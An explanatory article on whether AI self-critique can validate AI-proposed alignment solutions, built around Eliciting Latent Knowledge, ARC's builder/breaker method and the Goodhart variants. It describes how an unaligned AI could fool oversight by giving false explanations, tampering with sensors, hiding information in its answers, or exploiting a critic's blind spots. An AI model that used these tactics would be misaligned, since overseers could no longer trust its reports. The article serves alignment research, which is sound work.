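# AI Self-Critique as a Check on AI-Proposed Solutions

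## An AI proposes solutions and then tries to defeat them

In AI self-critique, an AI model proposes a solution to a problem and then looks for flaws in it. The model that proposes the solution is the *generator*, the model that looks for flaws is the *critic*, and each specific flaw the critic alleges is an *objection*. In self-critique one model fills both roles, though people also use one model to criticise another's work. When a more decisive test is available, such as running a program to see whether it crashes, critique mostly saves time. An open research problem may have no such test, and then most of the evidence for a proposal can be that it has withstood criticism.

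In 2023, the researcher John Wentworth argued in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* that people who cannot recognise good alignment research (research on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) cannot safely hand that research to an AI. A reader replied in the comments with a small experiment. The reader pasted about eight paragraphs describing an open problem, Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), into OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT and asked for solutions. ChatGPT gave three. The reader then asked how an "unaligned" system, one with aims its developers did not want, might defeat them, and ChatGPT listed four ways.

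The reader claimed no novelty and offered the exchange as a simple proof of principle. Chatbots have improved greatly since then, so the transcript is not a reliable indication of what a current model would write. It is still useful because it shows the procedure in two prompts, on a problem where human researchers had already done the same work and published the results.

### The vault, the diamond and the camera

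*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), poses the problem using an imaginary security system. A building called the SmartVault holds a diamond. An AI operates the building's many sensors and actuators because no human knows how to work them all. The AI contains a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would show if the vault carried out those actions. The AI searches through many candidate sequences and picks one whose predicted video people would rate as good. People judge only the video because they often cannot follow the actions.

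The video can look good even when the diamond is not safe. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. The raters see a diamond and approve. An AI that learns from their approval then has a reason to help thieves do this.

More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors but don't rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might fool them all and because they dislike a setup in which people must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. They would rather ask the AI. If the predictor correctly forecasts what a doctored camera will show, its computation must somewhere represent the doctoring. This information is latent knowledge, which the model uses in its predictions but people cannot see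 on the screen.

To find out what the predictor represents, developers could train a second output of the same network, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. But they can only train it on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One, the direct translator, puts what the predictor represents into human terms. The other, the human simulator, answers with what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ when tampering is too clever for people to notice, which is when the answer matters. And if people mislabel even one training case, the human simulator scores better, because it reproduces their mistake.

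The problem has persisted since the chatbot of 2023. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that no strategy of training by feedback on an agent's behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Such training may still happen to work, and the theorem does not apply to strategies that also take account of what goes on inside the model.

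### Three proposals and four attacks

ChatGPT's first suggestion was to train the vault's AI to explain its actions, including which sensor readings it had relied on, and to compare the explanations with the sensor data. It also suggested testing the sensors by staging controlled scenarios and comparing predicted consequences with actual outcomes. Finally, it suggested using counterfactual reasoning or "robustness analysis" to find situations in which the AI would have an incentive to undermine the sensors, then taking "proactive measures" to remove the incentive.

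When asked how to defeat these solutions, ChatGPT answered that an unaligned vault could give false or incomplete explanations. It could tamper with the sensors, physically or through software. It could produce adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a checking system go wrong. It could also use strategic deception, appearing to comply while pursuing its own goals, for instance by choosing which actions to explain. ChatGPT concluded that mechanisms able to withstand such attacks would be critical.

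ChatGPT's criticisms are all reasonable, and some come close to a serious flaw in the explanation proposal. In the vault story, tampering corrupts the sensor data. An explanation that the trapdoor caught the thief and the camera shows the diamond in place would match a doctored feed perfectly, so comparing the two would not expose the tampering. Spelling out this case would have defeated the proposal, but ChatGPT only observed that explanations can be false.

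Sensor tampering is a weaker objection to sensor tests, because the whole problem already assumes tampering. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center's rules for a contest it ran in early 2022, already contained a better one. It lists conditions under which a new proposal should still work. One is that, after tampering, there may be no further action that would reveal anything wrong, because the camera and actuators are no longer connected to the world and a simulation convincing to humans has replaced them. Suppose the vault's owners stage a test by removing the diamond themselves. A working camera would pass by showing the empty pedestal, but a tampered one would also pass, because the simulation would show the same thing. The proposal also needs somebody to know the "actual outcomes", and people in the vault story have no trusted way of knowing them.

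ChatGPT aimed its four attacks at sensors, explanations and "the transparency mechanism", and none at its counterfactual proposal. It had not said who would do the reasoning, about which model, or what the proactive measures were, so there was hardly anything to attack, and the lack of an attack is not evidence that the proposal works. The researcher Abram Demski entered a more detailed counterfactual proposal in ARC's contest. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a method in which one picks a question and supposes a different answer to it. One then makes the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that gets the reporter to give that answer, reruns the later parts of the predictor's computation, and examines the reporter's answers to other questions. This is detailed enough for a critic to ask what the smallest change would be if the reporter were a human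 simulator, and whether its answers to the other questions would reveal that it was one.

The objections about adversarial examples and strategic deception have the opposite fault to the vague proposal. A critic could raise them, word for word, against almost any scheme for monitoring an AI, so they don't help distinguish sound proposals from unsound ones.

The largest gap is that ChatGPT issued neither passes nor failures, where a *pass* is the critic's verdict that a proposal has survived its attack. The reader got three ideas and four worries, but no statement of which ideas had survived. The second prompt did not call for verdicts. Its question was how a system might defeat the mechanisms, which assumes that ways exist, and a compliant chatbot will supply some. Nobody asked for a revised proposal that would answer the attacks, either.

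### How a builder and a breaker do it

ChatGPT's two turns have the outline of a method that Christiano and colleagues used throughout their own work on ELK. They describe it as a game between a builder, who proposes training strategies, and a breaker, who tries to show how each could fail. One person can play both. A round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, a specific way the world and the AI could be, in which the strategy might fail.
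3. The builder says what reporter the strategy ought to produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the case is inconsistent or implausible, or that the strategy would produce the good reporter after all, and may demand more detail from the breaker in order to do so.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker must find another test case, and if the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy. The standard is worst-case, so one coherent scenario in which the strategy fails is enough to reject it, however unlikely. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they feared that methods that work on today's systems could break down quickly and with little warning once AI systems outsmart people.

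The breaker has to do more than say "the AI might deceive us," which establishes none of the three things a counterexample to an ELK strategy must show: that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. The natural way to show the third is to have the model correctly predict the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event took place. The human simulator counterexample shows all three, and it includes a mechanism and an explanation of why training would fail to weed it out.

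In a further round, the builder responds to the human simulator counterexample by suggesting that a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool human observers, and then label what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera. The operator exploits number 9. The observer considers numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates the observer now gives wrong answers in training, so the original counterexample no longer works. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates an ideal observer, one who checks all hundred. This reporter matches the operator's labels as well as an honest one could, but it still fails if the AI later exploits some fact about transistors that no human knows. The builder then proposes using AI assistants to expand what humans know, and the breaker counters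 that too.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) applied the method to outsiders' ideas in a contest. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, along with 24 honorable mentions of $1,000. The judges weighed each objection by how much the breaker had to assume. Many entrants proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI do some task, on the theory that honest answers are the most useful. The breaker first objected that a reporter could pass hidden information to the second AI through its choice of phrasing. ARC judged that a reporter can essentially always do this, so proposals defeated by this objection earned only an honorable mention. Other entrants prevented it by restricting the form of the answers and checking them for consistency. To defeat these proposals, the breaker had to assume that a reporter could efficiently hide information in facts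 that can't be determined from the camera. The judges considered this a substantial extra assumption and awarded prizes to proposals that forced the breaker to make it.

So the judges gave prizes to proposals they could still break. Christiano and colleagues wanted a strategy for which they could find no counterexample "despite trying hard", but they described even such a strategy as only ready to start being tested in practice.

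### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

A critic that issues verdicts can pass an unsound proposal (a *false acceptance*) or fail a sound one (a *false rejection*). In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski treats the game as cooperative, with each player primarily responsible for avoiding one of these errors. The breaker keeps bad plans from being accepted, while the builder answers objections to keep good plans from being rejected. ChatGPT's attacks went unanswered, and nobody in the exchange had the job of defending a proposal against a bad objection.

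Demski also holds that a counterexample should target the central idea of a proposal and rule out as many similar proposals as possible. The human simulator defeats a whole class of proposals because feedback consistent with the intended lesson is also consistent with learning to predict the feedback. Given this reason, a builder can see that a proposal might escape the counterexample if it doesn't depend on feedback alone. ChatGPT's "strategic deception" objection is also broad, but it doesn't show a builder what kind of proposal would escape it.

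One commenter on Demski's post worried that the builder/breaker method can wrongly reject solutions because it leads researchers to take speculative dangers as given. A breaker imagines a failure, everyone rules out the simple approach, and the search moves to increasingly contorted solutions. The commenter's example was ordinary reward training, which builder/breaker arguments seem to dismiss before anyone has examined the conditions under which it would go wrong. Demski answered that the builder may argue that a counterexample is improbable, and suggested that the fault might lie in how people apply the method. The commenter and Demski can both be right, because the rules allow the builder's reply but a person or model asked only for attacks will never make it.

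When one model both proposes and critiques a solution, it can make a *shared error*, a mistake that the critic misses for the same reason the generator made it. For example, a model that misunderstands the problem may propose a flawed solution and then fail to see the flaw. A shared error leads to false acceptance, and more objections from the same model may not expose it.

### When passing becomes the goal

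A pass is a *proxy*, something people measure in place of what they care about. Here, they care whether the proposal is sound. The picture on the vault's camera is likewise a proxy for the diamond. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking the real goal once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it".

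*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses a simple model to classify the ways optimising a proxy can fail to serve the goal. In the model, a regulator cannot observe the goal directly, so it accepts every state of the world whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. When an AI critiques proposals, the states are the proposals, the goal is soundness, and the score is the critic's judgement. The 2023 exercise put no optimisation pressure on that score, because ChatGPT wrote its proposals once and nobody selected among them or rewrote them. Pressure begins when someone asks for, say, fifty proposals and keeps the one the critic rates highest, or revises a proposal until the critic stops objecting. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proved that whether over-optimising a proxy is merely useless or actively harmful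 depends on how the largest gaps between proxy and goal are distributed.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four forms, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs with any imperfect measure, because selecting for a high score selects partly for the goal and partly for error in the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest candidates will seldom be the best players. Similarly, some proposals pass because the critic's errors happened to favor them, and stricter selection by the same critic does not remove this effect.

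*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which people first saw the proxy match the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low when the wind is stronger than they can tolerate. Similarly, a critic that judged short, familiar proposals reliably may approve a long, intricate one simply because the critic cannot follow it.

In the *causal* form, the person using the measure changes it directly, which breaks its connection with the goal. For example, a teacher who changes students' grades has not improved their learning. Similarly, someone revising a proposal can remove an objection without fixing the flaw, either by deleting the sentence that drew the objection or by adding an assurance that the danger will not arise.

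*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. In the standard example, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legendary, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. When the measure is whether a proposal passes the critic, the agent to worry about is the generator. If training has rewarded it for getting proposals through, it may learn which flaws the critic overlooks and write proposals with those flaws. Self-critique makes this easier because the generator and the critic are the same model, with the same blind spots.

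## The dispute over whether this counts as validation

The dispute is over how hard it is to judge whether a proposal for a problem like ELK is any good once it has survived an AI's objections. Few people doubt that an AI can produce both the proposals and the objections. Optimists hold that judging proposals is much easier than inventing them, so people should benefit greatly from letting an AI do the inventing and the attacking. Pessimists think judging is the hard part in a field nobody understands well, and that a large volume of polished AI work makes it harder.

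### Judging as the easier job

Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, set out the optimistic view in *alignment mvp* (2022). He suggested that researchers could build a "minimal viable product" rather than solve alignment once and for all. This would be an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align its more capable successors. It wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try more things in parallel. Leike wrote that, in his experience, judging the promise of someone else's alignment idea is much easier than thinking of a good one. He asked what the best of 100 ideas from a future model would look like, or the best of 1,000,000.

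Leike acknowledged that the plan depends on humans being able to recognise a good proposal, possibly with help from an AI they trust. He added that if they can't, they will also have trouble adopting proposals that humans write. So anyone who thinks evaluation is hopeless is objecting to the whole field, not just to using AI in it.

A later review of *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* made a similar point against Wentworth. The reviewer agreed that his warnings were relevant but thought he had not addressed the main source of hope, which is that validating an idea is easier than generating it. If that were mostly false, the reviewer argued, marketplaces of ideas wouldn't work at all, and someone who had fully solved alignment would be no better at convincing people than someone with a wrong solution. The reviewer did not think we live in that world, but expected AI help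 to be useful only if people move one step at a time, reflect at length on what the AI proposes, and have strong safeguards against deception.

*The Future of Facts* (2026) separates three cases, which people tend to conflate, where judging an answer is easier than producing one. Picking a name from a list is easier than remembering it. Checking a finished solution to many computational problems is easier than finding one. And people can see that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant without being able to write anything like it. An ELK proposal doesn't fit comfortably into any of these. Nobody has seen the right answer before, so there is nothing to recognise, and there is no rule for checking a candidate answer as there is for a completed sudoku, so a judge may have to rely on something closer to taste.

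The principle also has exceptions. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike acknowledged that encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and that signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. He claimed only that research, including alignment research, is easier to evaluate than to produce. In the online discussion of his 2022 post, he also said he thought the strongest version of his view was unlikely to be true. In that version, people could tell every good proposal from every bad one, or at least never accept a bad one. He was more hopeful about a weaker version, in which AI assistance makes people better at evaluating proposals than people and AI together are at generating them.

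### An early test of AI critics

Leike was also one of the researchers who tested whether AI assistance helps. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), he, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained OpenAI language models to write short criticisms of summaries. The models are many generations old, so the results provide little evidence of how well a current one would do, but the experiment is still useful because it separately measured several abilities that the word "evaluation" covers.

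Paid reviewers read a passage, a question about it and a summary that answered the question, then listed every flaw they could find in the summary. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight criticisms written by a model. The summaries came from the same model that wrote the criticisms, from people trying to write good summaries, and from people who had planted a subtle flaw.

Reviewers with assistance found about 50% more flaws. When the model had written the summaries itself, which is the self-critique case, assisted reviewers found something wrong with 78% of them, compared with 54% for reviewers working alone. The assisted reviewers might have been accepting bad objections, so Saunders and colleagues looked at the summaries with planted flaws, whose writers knew what was wrong with them. Assisted reviewers found these flaws 45% of the time and unassisted reviewers 27%. The writers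 judged about the same share of objections to be valid in both groups, 71% with assistance and 73% without.

This is decent evidence for Leike's weaker claim, since people did recognise flaws they would otherwise have missed. But the task was easy for humans. It took them about ten minutes, and they could settle an objection by looking at the passage. Saunders and colleagues listed this as a limitation and warned that results on an easy task might not carry over to hard ones. They also wrote that some questions, such as how to solve climate change, may have no simpler piece for people to check.

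In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to critique their own summaries improved even faster. The researchers saw no strong reason to think this trend was fundamental, and did not know whether it would last if developers trained both abilities by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs.

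Another experiment tested whether a model can put into words everything it can detect. A model wrote two answers to each question, and the researchers picked the better one in two ways. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each answer contained a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a criticism of each answer, and a human judged whether the criticism was valid and how serious it was. On summaries, the estimates led to better choices than the criticisms did, and larger models did not close the gap. On addition and reading comprehension, the criticisms led to better choices.

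A model may be able to identify a poor answer without producing an objection that shows why it is poor. Saunders and colleagues took this to mean that large models might have relevant knowledge they do not or cannot express. They also suggested that a model might recognise a careless contributor's writing style and mark the answer down without having found anything wrong with it. Either way, the lack of a written objection doesn't show that the model rates the proposal highly. Someone running a self-critique can also ask for a rating, and treat a low rating with no objections as a reason to keep looking for flaws.

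### The Client who cannot tell

Wentworth thinks people who hand alignment research to an AI would be in the position of the Client in "The Expert", a comedy sketch he begins his case with. The Client asks for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent. The Expert spends a minute trying to explain that nobody can draw them, and the Client concludes that it is possible "in principle".

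Several things can go wrong for such people. The Expert might conceal problems in work that looks right. Both might wrongly believe they have understood each other. An honest Expert might set aside a confused request, do what seems sensible, and misjudge what the Client wanted. The Client may not even hire a real Expert, because it takes some expertise to tell experts from confident people who know nothing. With an AI, prompts and training take the place of hiring, and a person who can't distinguish expert writing on alignment from inexpert writing can't reliably reward the expert kind.

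Wentworth is most troubled that the Client does not notice the failure, because people usually improve a bad process by seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* he recommends that the Client learn more about the subject, and he expects each improvement in understanding to help, even if it remains partial. He doesn't claim that outsourcing is useless to everyone who isn't a full expert.

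One commenter replied that this proves too much, since people constantly hand over work they could not do themselves. Another listed projects that were hard to carry out but easy to judge. Apollo 11 took extraordinary engineering, but anybody could see the astronauts land on the moon and come home. Wentworth answered that outsourcing usually works because the product is standardised and other experts can tell when somebody botches it. His uncle, who is in the septic business, hired a developer to make a simple app for tracking customers. The uncle could see that the result was slow and buggy, but he could not tell in advance which developers were competent, and he couldn't afford to pay one after another to build the whole app.

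The uncle's task was easier because he could see the app go wrong. People can't yet test a plan for aligning a much smarter system on such a system, and Wentworth expects that by the time they can, it will probably be too late to learn from the result.

Recent writing about AI-assisted research gives the pessimists some support. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that reviewing somebody else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the author's logic before judging it. It predicts that most errors will come from plausible work that a tired researcher approves without checking carefully. This argument rests on experience rather than measurement. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI systems across the research process, concludes that they are better at producing research-like work than at verifying it. Automated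 peer reviews can be coherent and consistent while missing decisive flaws in method or giving inflated scores. This is a problem for Leike's weaker claim, which relies on AI systems to help with verification.

### Four reasons to expect hidden errors

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, extends the pessimists' case to AI agents that do most of the research. It argues that even if the agents are not secretly trying to sabotage the work, people could confidently deploy a dangerous system.

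The difficulty arises with "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Examples include deciding how much an honesty test reveals about a future model's behaviour and combining many uncertain findings into an overall estimate of whether the next model is safe. Scientists have made similar errors of judgement before. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without supporting evidence, that light travels through an invisible "aether", until experiments and a better theory eventually corrected them. But in alignment research, an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to deploy a misaligned system before anyone discovers the mistake.

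If humans make such errors anyway, why worry more about an AI's? Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons.

- Developers train agents to produce work that human judges approve of. The judges penalise the mistakes they notice, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones they miss.
- An agent's mistakes may not look like a person's. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and thereby reveal to the model under examination what the test is for. A human researcher is unlikely to do that, so a reviewer may not think to check for it.
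- Some arguments may be beyond human judgement, because they use unfamiliar concepts or rely on patterns that an AI has picked up from enormous amounts of data.
- Agents that share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data and training methods will tend to be wrong together. Ten papers that each find a model safe look like strong evidence, but if all ten depend on one mistaken assumption, they are worth little more than one. The overall conclusion can then be far too confident even if each paper is right about its own uncertainty.

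The paper makes an argument and does not compare the error rates of human and AI researchers. Bowkis and colleagues appropriately conclude only that AI-generated alignment research *could* contain more errors after human review than the equivalent human work, and they add that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. Their four reasons are not equally well supported. Copies of one model certainly share weights, but it is uncertain how much this leads them to make the same mistakes. Arguments that no human can follow are mainly a concern for systems far more capable than today's.

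Leike has since conceded part of the case. In *Alignment is not solved*, written in January 2026 when he was at Anthropic, he said his team had not made much progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. Even so, he was more optimistic about alignment than ever, partly because much of alignment research is measurable. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, provides an example. AI agents proposed training methods and data to reduce ten alignment failures that public benchmarks can measure, and the best methods reduced them significantly. Leike also expects people to be able to read and understand the work of a human-level automated researcher, since alignment is their own field. When a commenter raised the problem of correlated errors, he agreed that it was worth worrying about and said he expected humans to keep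 evaluating the important results for a time.

By 2026, the two sides were closest to agreeing about research that a benchmark can score. They disagreed most about research that benchmarks can't score, which is usually what people are doing when they ask an AI to criticise an untested idea.

### Leaving the validation to people

The commenter who posted the ChatGPT transcript took a position between the two, arguing that ChatGPT could both propose solutions to ELK and try to defeat them, as long as humans could still verify the results. The commenter said they could have submitted ChatGPT's ideas to ARC's contest if it had still been running, and the judges would have scrutinised them like any other entry. The commenter agreed that outsourcing fails when people have no good way to verify a solution, but said this is equally true of outsourcing to humans.

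But the commenter also hoped, more ambitiously, that even if nobody can yet verify that an AI is aligned, people might be able to verify proposed *methods* of verification, and get the AI's help with those. Wentworth answered by imagining the Client making the same suggestion. The Client is told that she needs to understand lines and geometry before she can check the Expert's work, so she proposes to outsource the checking and verify only the plan for doing it. This won't work, because she needs to know the same geometry to judge the plan. Wentworth advised her to stop inventing plans at ever higher levels and draw some lines on paper.

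The commenter replied that the Client does have a decent test, since she can look at a drawing and say whether it is what she had in mind. They also granted that alignment has no equivalent test and that bad solutions can seem compelling. Both sides accept that AI can be useful up to the limit of what its human validators understand, but they disagree about how much those validators already understand.

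The contest is a favourable case for the commenter, because its judges knew the problem about as well as anyone. Even they did not certify any entry as sound.

When people can't judge a piece of work directly, they can sometimes judge how it was produced. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation, as opposed to output-focused evaluation. For example, you can assess the accuracy of a string theory textbook by examining the book or by asking who wrote it and how. Most real evaluation combines the two, and the process matters more as the output becomes harder to assess.

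The pessimists can reply to Leike's point that bad judges would have to reject human proposals too. People often have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do honest work rather than just telling them what they want to hear, and Carlsmith notes that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI. Someone could therefore reasonably accept an argument from a trusted colleague but not accept an identically worded argument from a chatbot.

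A similar exchange took place under Leike's 2022 post. One commenter supposed, using made-up numbers, that 2^200 possible documents look like promising alignment proposals to a human reviewer and only 2^100 of those are correct. A document picked at random from the promising ones is then correct with probability 2^100 / 2^200, or 1 in 2^100, and choosing the ones that look even better does not help. A critic of this kind of argument objected that it applies equally to documents written by humans, and nobody believes that persuasive human research is correct that rarely. This is a good objection because neither humans nor AIs pick documents at random. The reply was that human authors can examine their own reasoning as well as the finished text, so the chance that a persuasive document is correct depends largely on how it was produced.

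To gather evidence about an AI's process, Carlsmith suggests examining what goes on inside models and studying how they behave on tasks where people can check the answers, to learn how they will behave where people can't. He is most hopeful about research that experiments or formal methods can test. He is less hopeful about what he calls conceptual research, where people rely mainly on thinking and arguing and have a weak record of settling questions. An ELK proposal with no system to try it on is conceptual research. Carlsmith would automate the experimental research first, and use it to test and improve methods of evaluation before relying on AI for the rest.

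### Refuting a proposal and failing to refute it

A valid counterexample defeats a proposal no matter who found it. If ChatGPT had raised the case of the disconnected camera, it would have counted against ChatGPT's own plan to stage tests of the sensors, whether ChatGPT was clever, honest or lucky. A reader would only have needed to follow the scenario and see that the tests would still pass.

When an AI critic finds no flaws in a proposal, the reader has no argument to check. The proposal may be sound, or the critic may have searched badly, and the reader can only tell which by learning something about the search. In Carlsmith's terms, people can evaluate an objection as an output, but they have to evaluate a finding of no flaws largely through the process that led to it.

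Saunders and colleagues described the same structure using complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. A good proposal is one to which no recognisable objection exists. The claim that there is such a proposal is written ∃x ∀y ¬R(x, y), where R(x, y) means that a human would recognise y as a valid objection to proposal x. Checking R for one objection may be easy, but ruling out every possible objection is difficult, so the human leaves that search to the critic. This is safe in the theory because the critic has unlimited computing power and will find a valid objection if one exists, whereas a real critic can miss it.

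Self-critique also requires invention, so "judging is easier than inventing" describes it poorly. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) distinguishes judgement, which applies a specification to something, from writing the specification, which means generating it from scratch. A critic must likewise generate the list of things a proposal has to withstand. Reading a finished objection is easy, but the critic has to think of it first and may miss the one that matters.

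In Leike's best-of-1,000,000 idea, an AI critic could help people reject many bad proposals for reasons they can check, which is useful and doesn't require much trust in the critic. But the remaining proposals would include both the sound ones and any whose flaws the critic had missed. Leike noted that avoiding accepting bad ideas is much more important than avoiding losing good ones, because a computer can always generate more. By that standard, how well the critic searches for flaws matters most for the proposals it could not refute.

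The reviewer's marketplace of ideas is a better example, though mainly because a marketplace involves such a thorough search for flaws. Nobody has proved that AES, the encryption standard that protects much of the world's data, is secure. People trust it because cryptographers have spent a quarter of a century attacking it, with different methods and every incentive to succeed, and have found no practical break. Their failure is strong evidence that it is secure. One model's failure to think of an objection in a few minutes is the same kind of evidence, but much weaker.

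Wentworth's argument is strong when the critic passes a proposal. A sound plan and a plan whose flaw the critic missed look the same to the Client, so she still won't notice the flaw. His argument is weaker when the critic objects, because a concrete counterexample can show a flaw to someone who would never have found it, as happened with the reviewers of 2022. But this only works if the person can follow the counterexample, and the Client in the sketch can't. The Expert is right that the job is impossible, and the proof is short, since two lines on a flat sheet that are perpendicular to a third are parallel to each other. He tries to explain this, but the Client carries on regardless.

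A person who can't follow objections can also be misled by bad ones. Saunders and colleagues warned that a misleading criticism of a good answer may be indistinguishable from a good criticism of a poor one. So the rule that a counterexample counts "no matter who found it" applies only to valid counterexamples, and someone has to establish that they are valid. How much a valid counterexample proves also depends on the goal. Under ARC's worst-case standard, it rules out the proposal. If developers only want a method that usually works, an improbable failure lowers their estimate of the method's reliability but doesn't rule it out.

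The four reasons given by Bowkis and colleagues mostly concern passes. A critic's search can miss errors that resemble the ones reviewers miss, errors of an unfamiliar kind, and errors that the generator and critic share, but that doesn't undermine any valid counterexample it finds. Arguments beyond human judgement are a more general threat, because people may be unable to judge the counterexample either. Even then, a critic can sometimes point to one step in a long argument that a person can check and find false.

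The commenter's division of labour works for the objections. An AI can propose solutions and object to them, and people who understand the subject can decide which objections succeed. If no objection defeats a proposal, people still have to assess it themselves, unless they know how often this critic finds a flaw when there is one. One way to measure that is to plant flaws. In the 2022 experiment, people working with the AI's criticisms still missed 55% of the planted flaws.

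## How much confidence a survived critique adds

How far to trust a proposal that a critic has passed depends on three things: how often the critic catches flaws, how often it passes sound proposals, and what share of the proposals were sound to begin with. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines all three.

### What one pass is worth

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. If 10% of a generator's proposals are sound, there is one sound proposal for every nine unsound ones, so the odds of soundness are 1 to 9. A pass multiplies the odds by a ratio:

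odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | sound) / P(pass | unsound)

P(pass | sound) is the probability that the critic passes a sound proposal, and P(pass | unsound) is the rate of false acceptance. Suppose these are 90% and 50%. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, so the odds that the proposal is sound rise from 1/9 to 1.8/9, or 1 to 5. The probability is now 1 in 6, or 16.7%.

Counting gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 proposals, 100 are sound and 900 are not. The critic passes 90 of the sound ones and 450 of the unsound ones, so 90 of the 540 proposals it passes (16.7%) are sound. These figures are invented, but a critic could plausibly reject few sound proposals and miss half of the unsound ones.

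Hidayet Aksu's *Odds Law* (2026) derives this formula for AI systems that check each other's answers, and points out that one check cannot multiply the odds by more than the ratio, however the generator arrived at its answer. A critic that passes everything has a ratio of 1, so its passes add no confidence. If a critic never passed an unsound proposal, a single pass would prove the proposal sound.

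The share of proposals that are sound before critique matters just as much. If half were sound, a pass from the same critic would raise the probability that a proposal is sound from 50% to 64.3%. If only 1% were sound, a pass would raise that probability from 1% to 1.8%. The 1% figure may be more realistic for an open problem such as ELK, since the judges of ARC's contest certified no entry as sound.

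*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) introduced *verifier gain*, the share of passed solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. In the example it is 16.7 − 10 = 6.7 percentage points. This is also the most that someone can gain by generating new proposals until one passes, because a proposal that passes after several attempts still has only a 16.7% chance of being sound.

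A critic's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right, does not determine the gain. The critic in the example is right about 90 sound proposals and 450 unsound ones, so its accuracy is 54%. A critic that ignores the proposals and passes 45% of them at random is right about 45 sound proposals and 495 unsound ones. Its accuracy is also 54%, but its gain is zero. A critic that failed every proposal would be 90% accurate without adding confidence to any of them.

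### Five passes with independent errors

One way to strengthen a weak test is to repeat it. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a system that solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Before accepting a solution, the system runs its AI verifier five times and requires a pass every time. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the same rule and explains the trade-off. An extra run can add an alleged error but never remove one, so repeating the check lets fewer flawed proofs through but also rejects more sound ones.

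To apply the rule to the example, assume first that the critic's errors are independent from round to round. This means that an unsound proposal which has already passed four times is no more likely to pass the fifth than any other unsound proposal. Then:

- A sound proposal passes all five rounds with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.590.
- An unsound proposal passes all five with probability 0.5⁵ = 0.031.
- The ratio is 18.9, so the odds of soundness become 18.9/9, or about 2.1 to 1, and the probability is 67.7%.

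Ten passes would give 97.5%. If its runs are independent, even a poor critic becomes a good one when run often enough. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves a similar result for majority votes among repeated checks, but warns that correlated calls to an AI judge do not meet the independence assumption.

The premise is unrealistic because it treats every unsound proposal as equally hard to fault. Some flaws are easy to see, and others may be shared errors that every copy of the critic misses. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an economist's account of doing theoretical research with AI agents, gives the example of a flawed lemma that both the proposer and the verifier accept.

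### Five passes when some flaws are invisible

Suppose 30% of the unsound proposals have a flaw that no copy of the critic can detect, but the single-round rates stay the same. Someone who ran the critic only once would notice no difference.

1. Proposals with an invisible flaw always pass. They account for 30 of the 50 percentage points in the false acceptance rate.
2. The other 20 points must come from the 70% of unsound proposals whose flaws are visible. Each of these therefore passes a single round with probability 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.286.
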